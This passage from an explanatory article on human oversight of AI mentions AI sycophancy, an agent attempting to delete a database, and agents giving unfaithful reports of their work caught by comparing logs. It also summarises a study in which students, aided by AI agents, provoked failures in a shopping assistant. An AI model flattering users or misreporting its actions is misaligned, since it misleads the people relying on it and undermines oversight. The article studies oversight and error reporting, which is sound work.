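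OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. The early trials will help only if OpenAI asks volunteers more than whether they like the model, because the A/B test had already shown that users liked it.

### Users who go looking for faults

Some users test models deliberately, as the Reddit users did when they submitted bad business ideas to ChatGPT. Researchers have tried to organise such efforts into audits. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students looked for harmful bias in Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They could compare two sets of pictures side by side, see examples of known problems and read each other's findings.

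They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different requests. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The student came from Pakistan and explained in the report why the difference was unfair. Ten professionals who evaluate AI systems reviewed the findings and considered them useful enough to act on.

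The reports also overlapped heavily. Of the 205 labels students used to mark which groups a fault affected, 37.1% were for race and 31.7% for gender. No report was labelled with certain other combinations, such as education together with disability. Some of this clustering may reflect where the model's faults were, but the examples also influenced where students looked. Students who viewed more examples reported more problems per request, but they often submitted slight variations on what they had seen. Showing students which topics others had neglected was a partial remedy, and 12 of the 45 said it prompted them to explore those topics.

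*WeAudit* shows that users can find faults when they set aside time to search, but they would probably notice a much smaller share during ordinary work. It also dealt with bias in pictures, where comparing images can reveal the fault. Comparing two business forecasts wouldn't necessarily show which one relies on a false claim.

A later experiment measured how often such searches succeed. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to provoke failures in a shopping assistant. Most had never tested an AI system this way. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and for 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports.

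On average, 4.0% of a student's attempts produced a failure without help, and 14.2% did with the AI agents. Of the 71 students, 35 produced no failures in either session. These figures measure how well people can make a model fail, which is a different skill from noticing a failure during ordinary use.

Unaided students tried an average of 2.5 types of attack each, but together they tried every type on the researchers' list. Only two students tried one of those types, extracting private information. If each of those two had made one attempt with a 4% chance of success, together they would have had about an 8% chance of finding a weakness.

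Help from AI made the reports less independent. When an AI draft was available, students submitted 150 of 160 reports without changing a word. The agent that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges in the assisted sessions, and students recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those 275. But by Park and colleagues' measure of a successful attack, only 51 of the 310 had succeeded. The two counts may be based on different definitions of failure, but several students also complained that the agent flagged exchanges too often.

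A triage team that received ten such reports might think ten people had confirmed a fault, when one AI system had raised the same false alarm ten times.

### What user feedback adds to a model's own checks

User reports are less valuable if a model can find and fix the same faults without them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this by planting errors in answers to difficult questions, many about programming. One error removed a condition from a command meant to delete inactive accounts, so it would have deleted every account. A large model then revised each answer, sometimes with feedback on the error and sometimes without.

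The model fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% when the feedback explained the correction, so explanations cut the share left unfixed by about two thirds. In a smaller comparison, the model fixed 92.8% of errors when the feedback only identified the problem and 89.7% when told only that the answer was wrong. A user who can't repair a fault can still help by pointing to it.

However, the paper's title claims more than this part of the experiment can show. The same model planted the errors and wrote the feedback, so it had information about the errors that real users often lack. Some users would also object to correct answers. The experiment measured the value of accurate feedback but not how often people provide it.

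Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took feedback from 1,000 cases in real conversations. The large model dealt with 89% of the users' objections with the feedback and 70% without it. These figures are less reliable, because another model judged the results and its verdicts agreed only weakly with human checkers'. A filter also classed only 47.9% of real feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it isn't vegan is expressing a preference rather than reporting a fault.

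The study's results are a strong reason not to leave triage entirely to AI. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the planted error, a more capable model comparing the two revisions chose the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. A company that used such a model to decide which user corrections to adopt would discard many good ones, particularly for errors that models struggle to fix by themselves, where it most needs users' help.

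### What the EU AI Act expects of people

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, which are subject to its strictest rules. Under *Article 14*, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

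The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers and other organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep any automatic logs that they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

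None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of what people use them for, and until 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. It did not change the content of the two articles. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

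The research supports some of these expectations better than others.

| What the Act expects | What experiments found |
|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Warnings reduced political persuasion but had no clear effect on flattery, and AI-trained physicians still did worse with flawed advice |
| Detecting unexpected behaviour | People rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands in one test and fixed 39% of planted programming errors in another |
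| Competence | Very experienced mammogram readers corrected 46% of wrong suggestions, and inexperienced readers 20% |
| Power to override | People often kept their own answers, but this included many wrong ones |
| Keeping logs | A detector that compared agents' reports with logs caught 87% of unfaithful claims |

The evidence therefore seems to support requiring competence and logs, as long as competence means skill at the particular task. Support for requiring awareness of automation bias is much weaker. The Act also sets no minimum catch rate, so it is unclear what "effectively" means if the people in charge miss more than half of the faults.

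When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker objected to 44% of wrong matches and 10% of correct ones, and their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would object to 69% of wrong matches and 19% of correct ones. Two checkers looking at the same blurred photograph are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

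The sales manager's forecast would probably not count as high-risk, so the main rule for that office is Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to every organisation that provides or uses AI systems. The 2026 amendments weakened this rule. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they must only take measures to support its development and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The EU says the stricter rule did not suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller firms.

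*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, makes clear that Article 4 requires no standard course or certificate. Even before the change, guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, said employers had no duty to measure what their staff knew.

Some short lessons have worked so poorly that the weaker duty may do little harm to error detection. The lack of any measurement is a bigger problem. An employer can comply by running a course that makes staff more suspicious but no better at telling good output from bad, and never find out. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping training records, partly because a lack of literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care. An attendance list might help an employer defend itself, but it wouldn't show that anyone can catch an error.

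### A safeguard or a way to shift blame?

Supporters of user review can point to faults that users found after developers missed them. Users also know things that developers don't, such as what a customer meant or which branch closed last year. Critics reply that a human checker can make an unsafe system look acceptable. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the economist Johannes Walter says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He adds that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result.

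*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, attributes part of the problem to how the law divides responsibility between AI providers and those who use their systems. It argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can tell staff about the bias, but the employer decides how many outputs each person must check in a day.

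Both sides can be right about the same job. A clerk who approves 200 AI-written letters a day, 2% of them faulty, and checks them as well as the EduPanel raters would stop nearly 400 faulty letters and let through about 500 in a working year of 225 days. Even this catch rate may be optimistic, because the clerk would have less than two and a half minutes per letter in an eight-hour day.

The 400 letters benefit customers. But if company policy holds whoever approved a letter responsible for its errors, the clerk takes the blame for the other 500. The company chose the system and the workload, and the evidence doesn't suggest that training would have let the clerk catch them all. Fear of blame also discourages reporting, which lowers r and weakens the collective safeguard.

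Critics of user review have the stronger case when one hurried person must approve individual actions and no other check exists. Supporters have the stronger case when a fault recurs, many people see it, and somebody can correct the system. An employer can find out which case applies to it by checking what happens after a user misses an error. User review is working as a safeguard if the error leads to a change in the system or the workload, but it mainly shifts blame if the only result is a reprimand.

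### What a working system needs

Reporting a problem should take little effort, and reports should go to somebody who can act on them. A button inside the AI tool could automatically attach the request, the answer and the log, so the sales manager wouldn't have to explain which three branches the assistant skipped. It should be separate from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because an error calls for a different response than an answer the user didn't like. Staff should also be able to report doubts without proving a fault or knowing how to fix it. The employer has to decide in advance who may read the reports, since some will contain customer records or private conversations.

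Whoever triages the reports then has to separate urgent ones from common ones. A single credible report that an agent tried to delete a database deserves immediate attention, while complaints about tone can wait until several people make them. Somebody should group the less urgent reports by behaviour and check whether different people wrote them independently. The next step is to try to reproduce the fault. In interviews with Park and colleagues, four professionals who evaluate AI systems wanted to know how testers had produced each failure, what the tests had covered, and whether the same attack still worked after a fix.

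Reports can't show how many faults went unreported, but two separate reviews of the same material can give an estimate. Suppose one team finds 12 faults in a batch of outputs and another finds 10, with 4 on both lists. The first team found 4 of the second team's 10, which suggests it catches about 40% of faults. The total would then be about 30 (12 ÷ 0.4). Together the teams found 18, so about 12 remain. If the teams tend to miss the same faults, the true number is higher. Planting known errors measures more directly how often staff notice and report particular faults.

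Employers have to set aside working time for all of this. An office that gets 107 flags on 1,000 AI outputs a week would need about half of one person's working week to spend ten minutes investigating each flag. Users also need time to report faults. If reporting a fault makes an employee miss a target, the employee, much like the manager who reviewed the forecast, loses out for a benefit that goes mostly to colleagues.

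People who report a problem should also be told whether they were right. Immediate feedback helped people learn to spot AI-written text, but feedback on a workplace report would usually arrive days later, so it might teach them less. The manager could still learn from it that the assistant had skipped three branches, or that the report was a false alarm because the assistant had read those branches' records under a different file name.
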